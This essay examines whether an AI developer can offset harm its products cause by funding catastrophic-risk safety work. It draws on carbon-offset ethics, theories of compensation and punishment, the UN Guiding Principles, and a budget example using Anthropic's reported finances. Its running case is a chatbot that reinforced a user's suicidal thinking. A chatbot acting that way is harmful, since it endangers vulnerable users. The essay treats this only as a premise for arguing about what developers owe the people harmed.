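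Safety spending might count as repair if the risk came from a model's knowledge of biology. If the model makes an engineered pandemic slightly more likely, its developer could fund vaccines that lower everyone's risk of dying in one by at least as much. The vaccines would have to arrive in time and reach the same people the model put at risk. If only rich countries could get them, people in poor countries would still bear the added risk. The developer couldn't count filters that stop the model from explaining how to make a pathogen, because its duty not to harm already requires them.

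Even a developer that passes may owe something if the harm occurs. Barry and Cullity say that conduct can be morally problematic even if it imposes no risk, and John and colleagues give an example. Carolina, a mercenary, fires several shots into the air so that the bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. Then she regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She has no idea who will put it on, so each person's risk falls back to what it was before she fired. She has still done wrong, and John and colleagues conclude that restoring everyone's prospects isn't enough to justify an action.

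Carolina's conduct is so bad partly because she meant to kill people, which a developer doesn't. But suppose she had fired into the air to celebrate a wedding. Someone hit by a bullet would still expect her to pay for the surgery, and she couldn't adequately answer them by saying that the vest had made the crowd as safe as before.

### Paying others to cause less harm

Barry and Cullity distinguish two ways of offsetting. *Sequestering* removes dangerous material from the environment, as trees remove carbon dioxide from the air. *Forestalling* stops other people from releasing it, for example by giving them cleaner cooking stoves. Under the Attributional Baseline, people get credit for sequestering but generally not for forestalling.

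A pandemic programme could do both. Vaccines protect people wherever a pathogen comes from, so they resemble an extractor. Paying DNA suppliers to screen their customers stops would-be attackers from making a pathogen, which is more like paying Ned. On Barry and Cullity's view, a developer could offset its own contribution to the risk with vaccines but not with screening, even if screening saved more lives.

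Berkey thinks this kind of result is a mistake. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, and a boater plans a trip that will add 100. He can extract 100 units for $100, or pay Ned $50 to cancel a trip that would also add 100. If he spends the whole $100 on extraction, Ned goes boating too and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If he spends $50 on Ned and $50 on extracting 50 units, it ends up with 1,050. The second plan costs the same and is safer for everyone downstream, but Barry and Cullity's test permits only the first.

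Berkey still thinks it would be wrong to pay Ned $50 and do nothing else, because the boater would be taking advantage of Ned's bad intentions to get a cheaper trip. He proposes that people who impose a risk must spend at least what it would cost to remove it fully by sequestering, and must spend it in whatever way lowers the total risk most. If extractors didn't exist, nobody could permissibly go boating, however much they paid Ned.

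This rule is better because it gives the people at risk more protection for the same money. It would also restrain a developer that relies on its rivals' recklessness. If making its own model safe would cost $100 million, and a rival would withdraw an equally dangerous model for $50 million, the developer could pay the rival but would have to spend another $50 million reducing the danger. If no amount of money could make its own model safe enough, paying the rival wouldn't justify releasing it.

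Berkey adds that people also shouldn't benefit from wrongs others have committed. Carbon offsets are cheap partly because so few people buy them, which leaves the least expensive projects available. If failing to offset is wrong, those who do offset should pay what offsets would cost if everyone bought them. Pandemic protection could likewise be cheap because other developers have neglected it, and on Berkey's view a developer would then have to spend more than the current price.

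All of this concerns people who are still at risk. If someone downstream already has cancer because of last year's boating, the boater can't pay for that person's treatment by extracting toxin or keeping Ned at home.

### Whether offsets reach the people at risk

Stefánsson argues in *Should I offset or should I do more good?* that even carbon offsets fail to meet the duty not to harm. The weather is so sensitive to small changes that a Sunday drive might cause a storm in one place, while the trees planted to offset it might prevent a drought in another. The storm's victims are unlikely to be the people spared the drought. If the duty not to harm is a directed duty, meaning one owed to particular people, the driver can't meet it by protecting someone else.

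Someone who breaks Abel's window owes it to him to mend it. Mending Beatrice's bicycle or Abel's car doesn't settle that debt unless Abel asks for one of those instead. Similarly, a person injured by an AI system might prefer that the developer spend their compensation on protecting other users. Only the injured person can make that choice, because the developer owes the money to them.

Stefánsson concludes that people who have emitted have more reason to give to a malaria charity than to offset their emissions. If offsetting doesn't meet the duty not to harm, it has to compete with other ways of doing good, and it does badly. Offsetting an average American's lifetime emissions might cost $6,000 and save between six months and seven years of life in total. The same money would probably save at least one child if it went to a malaria charity.

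Stefánsson's argument covers only individuals, but a similar conclusion seems to follow for companies. If a pandemic programme doesn't compensate the injured man, his injury gives the developer no special reason to fund it over malaria nets. The developer should choose the programme only if the programme does more good, or if the developer's own models are adding to the risk of a pandemic.

Barry and Cullity reply that Stefánsson confuses changing who gets harmed with making someone more likely to be harmed. If a lottery picks one of 100 people for some misfortune by drawing a numbered ball from a bag, someone who shakes the bag just before the draw will very probably change who loses. But each person still has a one-in-100 chance of losing, so shaking the bag imposes no risk on anyone. Emitting and offsetting can be like this, because nobody can predict whom either will affect.

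Offsets usually take effect later than emissions, so people face slightly more risk in the meantime. Barry and Cullity use an estimate that a lifetime's emissions cause six months of lost life, which assumes that the gases stay in the air for more than 1,000 years. They calculate that if the offsets work a year late on average, only about a thousandth of the harm remains, or around four hours. They note that a lifetime of driving does more harm than that to pedestrians.

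Others defend a middle position. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues that offsetting can meet some, though not necessarily all, of the duties people owe to specific individuals, and that this gives people a stronger reason to offset than to donate to an effective charity. Luke Elson thinks shifting harm from some people to others isn't unjust as long as the total doesn't increase. Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, answers that delays can increase the total, and that a defensible default could favour not emitting at all. Berkey, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, adds that doing more good sometimes comes first if the people at risk are unjustly well off.

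Barry and Cullity have the stronger argument about carbon, because it seems reasonable to judge a risky act by what people could know when they did it. But their reply depends on nobody knowing who will suffer. The developer has the name and medical bills of the man its chatbot injured, and it can't tell him that he was no more likely to be harmed than anyone else.

### The dilemma for theories that allow offsetting

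John and colleagues argue that any theory that lets people offset harm by helping others faces problems. They compare Nikita, who flies from London to Thailand and pays for trees, with Marvin, an arsonist who enjoys burning down a house with a family of six inside, then donates enough to a fire safety charity to prevent at least as many deaths. Nikita's flight causes about 0.0009 deaths in expectation. Her offence is far smaller than Marvin's, but if the weather is as chaotic as Stefánsson believes, both harm some people and protect others.

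Most people want to say that Nikita's offset works and Marvin's doesn't. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly holds that people can offset carbon emissions but not a nuclear attack on a city, a view he credits to Askell. John and colleagues try to show that this kind of position is unstable.

Suppose someone can make up for breaking a colleague's arm by giving $10,000 to a workplace safety charity. If they had broken it in a very slightly worse way, it would be odd if even millions of dollars were not enough, so some larger donation must work. The same reasoning applies to a third wrong slightly worse than the second, and so on up to murder. The theory therefore implies either that Marvin can offset his arson or that, at some point, a tiny increase in wrongness makes offsetting impossible.

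The proof shows that five principles can't all be true:

- *Minimal Offsetting*: someone can make at least one wrong act permissible by helping other people.
- *No Extreme Offsets*: at least one wrong act is too serious for any offset.
- *Non-Arbitrariness*: if an offset exists for one act, an offset also exists for any act that is only negligibly worse.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as wrong as B, and B is at least as wrong as C, then A is at least as wrong as C.
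- *Deontic Density*: between any two acts that differ noticeably in wrongness, there is a possible act that is worse than one and less bad than the other.

The last two principles guarantee a series of acts, each slightly worse than the one before, from the act that someone can offset to the worst imaginable. Non-Arbitrariness implies that if someone can offset one act in the series, they can also offset the next. They could therefore offset even the extreme acts, which contradicts No Extreme Offsets. John and colleagues think the best response is to give up Minimal Offsetting.

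Someone might try to keep it by denying that wrongness rises in small steps, perhaps because murder belongs to a separate class that is much worse than everything else. John and colleagues reply that acts with different risks of death lie between minor wrongs and murder. One act might give someone a paper cut, the next might carry a tiny chance of killing them, and the chance could rise slightly with each later act until the last is certain murder. It would be strange if wrongness jumped at one particular probability.

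The argument resembles the puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap being a heap, but a single grain is not a heap. People usually conclude that "heap" is vague, not that there are no heaps. A defender of offsetting could similarly say that the line between what people can and can't offset is vague, which is easier to accept than a sharp line at an arbitrary point. The dilemma is therefore weaker than John and colleagues suggest.

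But vagueness would help the developer only if the man's injury were near the line or on the minor side of it. Negligently encouraging someone to attempt suicide is closer to arson than to a holiday flight. If helping strangers could offset that, it is hard to see why it couldn't also offset a fatal case, and a company with a large enough safety budget could then make up for any number of deaths. Besides, the views that allow offsetting concern whether an act was permissible. Even if the pandemic programme justified releasing the chatbot, the man would still have a claim against the developer, just as Sally would have one against Susan.

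John and colleagues think Nikita may have a duty to pay for the trees once she has flown, but the payment doesn't make it true that she did nothing wrong. Similarly, the developer should continue with a valuable pandemic programme, but it can't fund the programme by withholding what it owes the man it injured.

### The United Nations rule for companies

The main international standard on the subject, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, is consistent with this position. The principles cover all companies, whatever their size or industry. John Ruggie, a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, drafted them after six years of research and consultation with governments, companies and affected communities, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011.

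Under Principle 11 of Ruggie's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies should avoid infringing human rights and should address any harm to those rights in which they are involved. According to the commentary, companies may also do other things to promote human rights, but this "does not offset a failure to respect human rights throughout their ...". A pandemic programme unconnected with the developer's own products would be one such activity.

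Principle 22 covers harm that has already happened. A company that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy, or cooperate in providing one, through legitimate processes. If the harm is linked to its products only through a business partner, and the company did not contribute to it, the company may help with the remedy but doesn't have to. Whether a developer had to help the injured data labeller would therefore again depend on how much it controlled her work.

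Under the principles, companies should prevent harm that might happen as well as remedy harm that has. This supports the separate-accounts reading but not the payment-first reading. Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with everything at once should start with the most severe harm, or with harm that delay would make impossible to remedy. Depending on the case, this could mean starting with either safety work or compensation.

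Some safety work can also be part of a remedy, because the commentary on Principle 25 lists guarantees that the harm will not happen again alongside apologies, rehabilitation and compensation. The injured man may care a great deal that the chatbot never encourages anyone else to attempt suicide, so correcting it could be part of what the developer owes him, but it would not replace his treatment. A pandemic programme does not guarantee that the harm he suffered will not happen again.

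Ruggie states that the principles create no new obligations in international law. The commentary also distinguishes a company's responsibility to respect human rights from its legal liability, which depends largely on national law. The man therefore couldn't sue the developer just for ignoring Principle 22. He would need a claim under his country's law, and a law that shields developers from liability could leave him without one.

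UN bodies have begun to apply the principles to AI. In 2025 the UN human rights office presented a report on technology companies, with particular attention to AI. According to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the report recommended that companies check their AI systems for human rights risks and set up effective ways for people to complain, and that states ensure victims can obtain remedies. It also raised the often exploitative conditions of people who prepare data for AI.

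A separate UN working group examined governments and businesses that buy or use AI systems but don't develop them. Its report, *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), warned that existing ways to obtain a remedy were "struggling to keep up" with the spread of AI. It noted that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of a system's life, including development.

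The human rights office published another report on 18 June 2026, which the University of Padova Human Rights Centre describes as a study of what international law requires of states throughout an AI system's life. The CADE Project's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* reports that the office also wants effective regulation and mandatory human rights checks for companies across the AI supply chain, including developers. The office's B-Tech Project, which applies the Guiding Principles to digital technology, has produced an AI toolkit. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) says the toolkit is meant to have human rights considered before a system has caused harm and reached the courts.

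### Whether good works replace repair in practice

Companies seem to use good works to make up for bad conduct. In *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility* (2012), the economists Matthew Kotchen and Jon Jungbien Moon studied nearly 3,000 publicly traded companies over 15 years, using ratings of their harmful and beneficial conduct. When companies did more harm, they also did more good. The effect was stronger in industries where misconduct attracts more public attention, which suggests that reputation was part of the motive.

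The good works were often in the same area as the harm. Companies with a worse environmental record, for example, tended to do more for the environment. But companies with problems in their corporate governance tended to do good works in other areas instead of reforming it.

The ratings don't show whether the people harmed received anything. A company that polluted a river could improve its environmental rating by compensating the residents or by planting a forest elsewhere. The study is good evidence that companies try to balance harm with good works, but it doesn't show that the good works take money away from victims.

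People who feel guilty can make the opposite mistake. In *What Is Moral About Guilt?* (2011), the psychologist Ilona de Hooge and colleagues report experiments in which guilt led people to treat the person they had wronged better, but at the expense of third parties rather than themselves.

These experiments involved individuals, so they are only suggestive about companies. But a developer under pressure to compensate its victims could easily do something similar by taking the money from its safety budget instead of its profits, which would put future users at greater risk. If the safety work keeps the developer's own models from harming people, the developer owes that work too, and it should look elsewhere for the compensation money first.

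## What is owed when the injured cannot be made whole

If the man whose suicidal thinking a chatbot reinforced had died instead of surviving with injuries, he would have lost far more. But the developer could not have paid for his treatment, and could have done little or nothing else for him. Smilansky (2013), in *A Difficulty Concerning Compensation*, argues that this is a general problem. The more someone wrongfully harms a person, the more compensation they owe, but only up to a point. Beyond that point they owe less, and eventually they may owe nothing. Smilansky calls this morally absurd but thinks it is true.

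English law used to have the same gap. Under a rule from the case of *Baker v Bolton*, nobody could claim damages for another person's death. According to Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, the rule led to the saying that it is "far less expensive to kill than to maim". Hansard records Lord Campbell's complaint in the House of Lords (*HL Deb 24 April 1846 vol 85 cc967-70*) that a man who broke his leg through a railway company's negligence had a remedy, but there was none if the company was even more negligent and killed him. Parliament responded with the *Fatal Accidents Act 1846*, which compensated the families of people killed in accidents but did nothing about what the dead person had lost.

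In *Non-Compensable Harms*, Karhu imagines that Jones wrongfully breaks Smith's finger, so Jones must pay the medical bills and make up for the pain and lost wages. If Jones had killed Smith instead, no payment could have made up for it. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so Jones would have had no duty to compensate Smith. Full compensation can also be impossible when the victim survives. If Wright disables Edwards for a year, he can compensate him in full, though at great expense, but if he paralyses Edwards for life, he may soon reach a point where nothing more he does will help.

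Perhaps people can still do something for the dead. If Smith wanted his sister to finish university, Jones could pay her fees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* suggests that the living have moral duties to past people, partly because of rights those people had while alive. The philosopher Lukas Meyer, as summarised by Prison Fellowship International, similarly argues that duties to victims can survive their deaths and call for symbolic compensation. Karhu accepts that such compensation may be possible but doubts that it could make up for the loss of decades of happy life. If the broken finger costs Smith 5 units of well-being and the sister's fees are worth 3 to him, Jones still owes Smith less for killing him than for breaking his finger.

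### A debt to the world

The puzzle depends on two assumptions. The first is that people who do more harm incur greater obligations. The second is that whatever a wrongdoer owes because of a harm, they owe to the victim. Smilansky reluctantly gives up the first assumption, while Karhu gives up the second.

Karhu argues that someone who wrongfully harms another person acquires a duty to promote the *impartial good*, in proportion to the part of the harm they cannot compensate for. The impartial good is whatever makes the world better overall, which includes making anyone's life go better. If Jones kills Smith, he therefore owes much more than if he had broken Smith's finger, but he doesn't owe it to Smith.

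The main premise is that people who wrongfully make the world worse must add back as much value as they removed. Karhu defends this by considering why wrongdoers owe compensation at all. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that compensation restores a moral balance, returning things to how they were before the wrong. An injury usually makes the world worse as well as the victim's life, so the same reasoning applies to both losses. A single wrong then creates two duties, one to the victim and one to improve the world.

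Suppose a developer's negligence reduces a user's well-being by 100 units, and treatment and money can restore 60. The developer owes the user those 60. The world is also worse by 100, and compensating the user makes up 60 of that. The developer must make up the remaining 40 by doing good elsewhere.

Now suppose the developer pays the user nothing and does 100 units of good elsewhere. It has made up for the world's loss, but it still owes the user 60, because the two duties are independent. Karhu therefore agrees that offsetting fails wherever compensation is possible.

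This also answers the objection that the thesis ignores the *separateness of persons*, the idea that a benefit to one person doesn't cancel a loss to another. Karhu claims only that the 40 units of good make up for the loss to the world, not for what the user lost.

Sometimes compensation would still benefit the victim, but the wrongdoer can't reasonably afford it. Karhu argues in *Proportionality in the Liability to Compensate* that some wrongdoers need not pay in full because the burden would be disproportionate. Suppose a small company owes a user 60 but can pay only 30 without going bankrupt. Money could still compensate the user for the other 30. It would be strange to excuse the company from paying the user that 30 and then make it spend the same amount on strangers.

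Karhu also considers whether a wrongdoer who cannot compensate the victim should suffer or repent instead. Suppose Jones, who has killed someone, spends several years volunteering in the Peace Corps, an American aid programme. Most people don't think morality requires this of everyone, but it is easier to believe that it requires something similar of a killer. If Jones came to enjoy the work, few people would say he had failed in his duty, so the duty doesn't seem to be a duty to suffer. A duty to repent would excuse killers who are incapable of remorse. These alternatives are even less plausible for a company, which has no feelings but can do good.

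### Whether work on catastrophic risk could pay the remainder

Karhu's thesis gives a developer its best argument for counting safety spending towards what it owes for past harm. On that thesis, the remaining 40 units are a duty to do good, and preventing a pandemic would do a lot of good.

But the work to reduce future risk would have to be additional. The developer has to bring the world back to where it would have been without the injury, and that world would have included any programme the developer was going to fund anyway. If it owes 40 units of risk reduction and had already planned 500 units of pandemic work, it must now do 540. Filters and tests for its own models don't count either, because it already owes those.

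The world may also never get its 40 units back. A programme that cuts the chance of a pandemic by one in a million will almost certainly save nobody, however many lives it saves in expectation, whereas the user's injury has already happened. Requiring guaranteed results would be too strict, because even a donation to a hospital can achieve nothing. But a developer that wants to be confident of making up for the loss should spend at least some of the money on something more reliable.

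Karhu suggests a further restriction but doesn't develop it. Perhaps wrongdoers should, when possible, do good in a way that addresses how they removed value from the world. After a suicide that a chatbot encouraged, this *fittingness constraint* would seem to favour crisis care, such as helplines and treatment for suicidal people, over pandemic defence.

Karhu mentions the constraint as one possible explanation of why wrongdoers who can't fulfil both duties should generally compensate the victim first. The other is that directed duties usually have some priority over undirected ones. If that priority is a sufficient explanation, the constraint is unnecessary. It is unclear how close the match has to be. Crisis care matches the cause of death, but Karhu describes the loss more broadly, as harm to a particular individual. On that description, treating malaria patients might match just as well.

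A strict version of the constraint has implausible results. Suppose a drunk driver kills a pedestrian and can give away £10,000. On average, the money would prevent a tenth of a death if it went to a road safety campaign and two deaths if it went to a malaria charity. Under the strict constraint, the driver would have to fund the campaign and would still owe most of what they owed before. But if the driver owes the world for the loss of a life, it is hard to see why saving someone from malaria should count for less than saving someone from a car.

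The constraint is more plausible as a way of choosing between programmes that do similar amounts of good. If the same money would do 40 units of good through crisis care and 45 through pandemic defence, the developer could reasonably choose crisis care. But if pandemic defence would do 4,000, the developer should choose pandemic defence, provided it has good evidence for that figure. Apart from fittingness, crisis care has the advantage that researchers can measure how many patients recover, which makes it harder for a company to exaggerate its results.

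### Protecting people from future wrongs

Tadros, in *The justification of punishment*, also thinks that wrongdoers must make up for what they can't undo. If he had assaulted someone, he says, he couldn't undo the assault, but he could protect the victim from another attacker and would have to do so even if this required a great sacrifice. Tadros uses this duty to justify punishment. When the state punishes offenders, it deters other people from committing crimes, and he thinks offenders owe that protection.

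According to Walen's (2012) review, Tadros argues in *The Ends of Harm* that an offender who can no longer prevent the harm must compensate the victim, and that one way to do so is to protect the victim from future attacks. He adds that offenders can exchange duties, like the Brazilian and Japanese developers, so punishing all of them protects all their victims.

A dead victim can't benefit from any of this. Pomona College's *Punishment and duties* (2014), a set of seminar notes, asks whether a killer would then have no duty, and Karhu thinks Tadros's argument has difficulty with such cases. Part of the answer is that a killer also owes protection to the people left behind. In *Response to Blumenson* (2015), Tadros argues that someone who kills one of a parent's children has a very strict duty to protect the others. In *Punishment and the Appropriate Response to Wrongdoing* (2017), he argues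 more generally that serious wrongdoers have duties to people other than their victims.

A developer could owe more on Tadros's view than on Karhu's. Karhu's thesis doesn't require any further good from a developer that can fully compensate an injured user. Tadros thinks that after a serious wrong, full compensation isn't enough if providing it burdens the wrongdoer little. He limits how much harm a wrongdoer must bear but not how much benefit they may have to provide. A company that could compensate a seriously injured user out of one day's revenue might have to pay to protect that user too, and perhaps other people.

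Walen objects that this doesn't settle when rich offenders have done enough. If the underlying duty is to compensate, it isn't clear why someone who has left the victim better off than before must keep paying until it becomes a hardship. Walen also asks why a victim who would rather have money should have to accept protection. Tadros allows victims to seek money too, and sometimes to choose what an offender does for them, as long as the burden is proportionate to the benefit. For example, a victim couldn't make an offender suffer serious harm just to get a clean car. Paying for an injured user's surgery easily meets this condition, so a rich developer shouldn't insist on giving the user protection instead.

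Some catastrophic-risk reduction would fit Tadros's duty, such as defences against engineered pandemics, which protect people from future wrongdoing. Defences against natural pandemics don't do this, though under Karhu's view, both could count.

A company might also argue that its safety work should reduce its punishment. *To Serve and Protect*, a critique of Tadros, suggests that his view may have counterintuitive implications when an offender lowers victims' risk in some way other than by being punished. Tadros accepts one such implication. He thinks the state shouldn't further harm a gang member who assaults someone, regrets it and is then badly hurt defending the victim from the rest of the gang. But the gang member has made a great sacrifice, and safety spending that a company hardly notices, or that wins it new customers, is not comparable.

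### Whether a rich wrongdoer gets off too lightly

Karhu notes that some estimates put the cost of saving a life in a very poor place at only several thousand pounds, so a rich murderer might seem able to make amends with a small donation. Karhu replies that this is possible only because some people are rich while others are desperately poor, which is almost certainly unfair. Rich people also find it easier to pay ordinary compensation. Karhu concludes that the problem is the distribution of wealth, not the thesis.

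This explains why the donation seems too small, but it doesn't fully solve Smilansky's puzzle. Suppose a developer would have to pay $50,000 to compensate a user for a broken leg, while a charity could save a life for $5,000. If the developer kills a user who has no family, it owes more good than if it had broken the user's leg, but it can provide that good for a tenth of the price. Smilansky complained that doing more harm could lighten the wrongdoer's burden, and here it still does. Tadros's view handles this better because it requires more from wrongdoers who can do a lot of good at little cost, though it leaves the amount vague.

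Philosophers such as John Taurek and Philippa Foot would reject Karhu's argument because they doubted that one outcome can be better than another overall, as opposed to better for someone. If they are right, the user's death is a terrible loss to the user and the family, but there is no separate loss to the world for the developer to make up. Karhu admits that the argument won't persuade anyone who holds this view. But a developer that justifies its safety programme by the total number of lives the programme can be expected to save could hardly use this view to avoid the debt.

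It is also unclear whether a debt to the world is a matter of corrective justice. *Corrective Duties/Corrective Justice*, a survey of the debate, suggests reserving the term "corrective duties" for duties that respond to wronging another person. Someone who picks mushrooms in a protected area may do wrong, but doesn't owe the mushrooms an apology. Karhu's debt begins with a wrong to a person, but the wrongdoer doesn't owe it to that person. Since nobody has a personal right to demand the 40 units, a company could easily keep putting them off.

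### What the developer owes the family

When a developer wrongfully causes someone's death, it usually harms the victim's family too. A bereaved parent may become depressed and unable to work, and the developer can pay for treatment and replace lost wages. Karhu treats this as a separate duty that doesn't solve the original puzzle, since Smith might have had no family, or Jones might have killed them too.

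Suppose a young man loses 1,000 units of well-being by dying, and each of his parents loses 100. The developer can restore 60 to each parent, so it owes them 120 in total. Once it has paid them, it owes the world 1,080, which is the 1,000 their son lost plus the 80 it can't restore to them. A wrongful-death settlement could cover what the developer owes the parents, but it wouldn't make up for what their son lost.

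The developer also can't treat the whole tragedy as beyond repair and go straight to funding research. The parents are alive and can still benefit from compensation, so no amount of work on pandemics reduces the 120.

Helping the family beyond what compensation requires could count towards the 1,080. For example, the developer could pay for the young man's sister to go to university, which might also fulfil one of his wishes. The developer could usually do more good by helping people in greater need. But if the parents want it to fund crisis care in their son's memory, and that would do about as much good as the alternatives, it should do what they ask.

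## How strong the priority of repair is when money is limited

A developer may not have enough money both to pay the compensation it owes and to fund work on catastrophic risk. Suppose a firm has $1 billion. Its products have wrongfully injured 2,000 people, and it owes each of them $400,000, or $800 million in all. It also wants to fund a $600 million safety programme that would cut the chance of an event that kills 100 million people by 0.001 percentage points, saving 1,000 lives in expectation. Doing both would cost $1.4 billion, so the firm is $400 million short.

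Assume for now that the danger comes from other companies' models, so the programme is a form of aid, and that the programme achieves nothing unless the firm pays for all of it. If the firm compensates every victim in full, it will have $200 million left, which is too little to run the programme. If it runs the programme, it will have $400 million left, which is enough to give each victim $200,000, half of what it owes them.

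### Three rules for the shortfall

Under a rule of *absolute priority*, the firm must pay the victims in full, even if the programme would save a million lives.

The yacht case in Douglas's *Should Institutions Prioritize Rectification Over Aid?* counts against giving repair absolute priority. Someone who has wrongfully done slight damage to a billionaire's yacht sees a child drowning in the marina. Douglas thinks they should save the child before they pay the owner, or instead of paying if necessary. A defender of absolute priority could say that a rescue only delays the payment by an hour. But if the rescuer could reach the child only by spending their last $500 on hiring a boat, almost everyone would hire it, even though the owner would then never get that money.

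The case doesn't show that the firm should choose the programme. A billionaire will hardly notice the loss, but someone with a serious injury may need the money for surgery or rent. The child will also certainly drown without help, whereas the programme has only a one-in-100,000 chance of making any difference. Someone could consistently put the child before the yacht and the 2,000 injured people before the programme.

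A rule of *extra weight* allows for these differences. The firm multiplies the benefit of repair, *r*, by a weight, *w*, and pays the victims if the result is greater than the benefit of the programme, *s*. To apply the rule, it has to compare money with lives. Suppose that going without the second $200,000 is a tenth as bad for each victim as dying. Paying it to all 2,000 people is then worth as much as saving 200 lives, so *r* is 200 and *s* is 1,000. The firm should pay the victims if *w* is more than 5 and run the programme if it is less.

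The answer depends just as much on *r* and *s*. If the victims need the second $200,000 for nursing care, and going without it is half as bad as dying, *r* is 1,000 and any weight above 1 favours paying them. If going without it is only a hundredth as bad as dying, *r* is 20 and the weight must be above 50.

The programme's benefit is easy to overestimate. If it really reduces the risk by only one in a million, it would save only 100 lives in expectation, and the firm should pay the victims even if repair has no extra weight. The firm should therefore ask outsiders to check its estimate of the reduction.

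Under a *threshold* rule, repair loses its priority once the reasons against it become important enough. Douglas words the principle about persons this way. A minor harm to someone else wouldn't override repair, but a child's life would. Douglas doesn't say where the threshold lies between the two. If it is 500 lives, the programme passes it by saving 1,000. The firm can then compare the benefits on equal terms, and it should run the programme because 1,000 is more than 200.

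A fixed threshold has strange results, though. If it is 500 lives, a firm that owed one person $400 would have to pay that person before funding a programme that would save 499 people. If it is one life, as the yacht case might suggest, repair would have no priority in any decision on this scale. The threshold could instead rise with what the victims stand to lose, so that it would take very little to outweigh a scratched yacht and a great deal to outweigh 2,000 serious injuries. But that amounts to giving repair extra weight, which makes extra weight the best of the three rules, though nobody has a precise way to set *w*.

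The firm might also be able to divide the shortfall between the victims and the safety programme. If a smaller programme would do proportionately less good, the firm could spend $600 million on the victims and $400 million on safety. Each victim would get $300,000, and the programme would save about 667 lives in expectation. The firm would still owe the victims $200 million.

### Victims who are unjustly well off

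The yacht owner's wealth matters partly because a rich person needs the money less. Berkey argues that it can also matter because some people have more than they would in a just society.

In Berkey's example, Jennifer's car gives off a gas that slightly raises the cancer risk of anyone within a quarter of a mile. In the past year she took five drives through a wealthy neighbourhood to relax, which raised each resident's risk by about one in 10,000. She could spend $1,000 to remove as much gas from the neighbourhood as she released there. She could instead spend the money to remove the same amount from a poor neighbourhood where cancer rates are 25 times as high, or give it to a malaria charity.

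Berkey accepts that Jennifer wronged the residents and has a special reason to make it up to them. But they are unjustly well off even after what she did, and Berkey thinks this weakens their claim enough for the other uses of the money to come first. The residents could hardly complain that she had cleaned the air in the poor neighbourhood and not in theirs, though she probably still owes them an apology.

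The malaria charity example doesn't show much about injustice. If 100 people live in the wealthy neighbourhood, Jennifer's drives will cause 0.01 cases of cancer in expectation. If the charity can save a life for $5,000, her $1,000 would save 0.2 lives, which is 20 times the expected deaths from her drives even if every case of cancer is fatal. Anyone who gives repair less than 20 times the weight of other aid would choose the charity whether or not the residents were rich.

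The poor neighbourhood is a better test. If it is equally crowded and each unit of gas adds the same risk, removing the gas there would prevent about as many cancers as removing it from the wealthy neighbourhood. Jennifer's reason to choose the poor one would then have to be that its residents already have less than their fair share. Many people would agree with Berkey about this case, but the stakes are very small and nobody is ill yet. A resident who had developed cancer because of Jennifer's driving would have a much stronger complaint.

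Berkey's argument would therefore help the firm only a little. Suppose 200 of its 2,000 victims were unjustly rich before their injuries and still are. If they all had to wait, the firm would save $80 million, a fifth of the shortfall. But the firm would be deciding which of its creditors deserved their money, and it has an interest in finding as many undeserving ones as possible. The argument also works only if the money goes to people who are worse off or to something that does much more good, so it wouldn't justify withholding $400,000 from a rich victim and keeping it for shareholders, who may be just as unjustly rich.

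### If the firm created the danger

All three rules compare repair with aid, but if the danger comes from the firm's own models, the programme falls under the duty not to harm, which is at least as strict as the duty to repair. Repair then has no extra weight, so the firm should compare the benefits directly. Since 1,000 is more than 200, it should run the programme and pay the victims the other $400 million as soon as it can. Someone who believes that repair has absolute priority over aid could accept this, because the programme doesn't count as aid in this case.

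But like the driver with bad brakes, the firm can usually remove the danger by withdrawing its models, and then it could pay the whole $800 million. The programme should come first only if withdrawing them wouldn't be enough to remove the danger.

Often a firm creates only part of a risk. Suppose repair and not harming each have a weight of 10, and aid has a weight of 1. If the firm creates none of the danger, paying the victims scores 2,000 and the programme scores 1,000, so the firm should pay. But if the firm's own models would cause a quarter of the deaths that the programme would prevent, preventing those 250 deaths scores 2,500 and preventing the other 750 scores 750. The programme then scores 3,250, so the firm should run it. With these weights, the programme scores higher than paying the victims once the firm's share of the danger passes one-ninth, or about 11%. A firm that gave this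 reason for putting safety first would have to admit that its models endanger people and explain why it was still running them.

### The rest of the firm's money

So far the firm has had only $1 billion. Suppose it also plans to spend $20 billion this year on expansion, such as data centres, chips and new staff. The $400 million gap is 2% of that, or about a week's worth of expansion if the firm spends the money evenly over the year. By giving up that much expansion, the firm can pay all its victims and run the whole programme.

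The firm can then pay its victims and still protect the people the programme would help, so it has to justify spending the last $400 million on growth instead of on the victims. It might reply that growth will pay for more safety work later. But even if the whole $20 billion would eventually fund another programme as good as this one, a 2% cut might lose 2% of the benefit, or 20 lives in expectation, while leaving the victims half paid is as bad as losing 200 lives.

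A manager with a fixed budget of $1 billion for both claims and safety has to choose between them, but the board that set the budget can change it and shouldn't treat the manager's dilemma as the company's.

Leading developers spend on a similar scale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion for the three months to 30 September 2026, so $400 million is a little over two days' spending. The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, over 100 times the cost of compensating all 2,000 victims and running the programme. Because the $800 million debt is invented, this comparison shows only what a company of Anthropic's size could afford, not what Anthropic owes.

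Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and paying another $400 million would have raised the loss to $967 million. But a company that can borrow and sell shares can pay its debts while making a loss. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees, and $400 million is less than 1% of that.

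The filing also makes it harder to argue that shareholders must come first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and with the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct". Injured users would clearly be among those people, though the duty to balance these interests doesn't determine how much weight each one gets.

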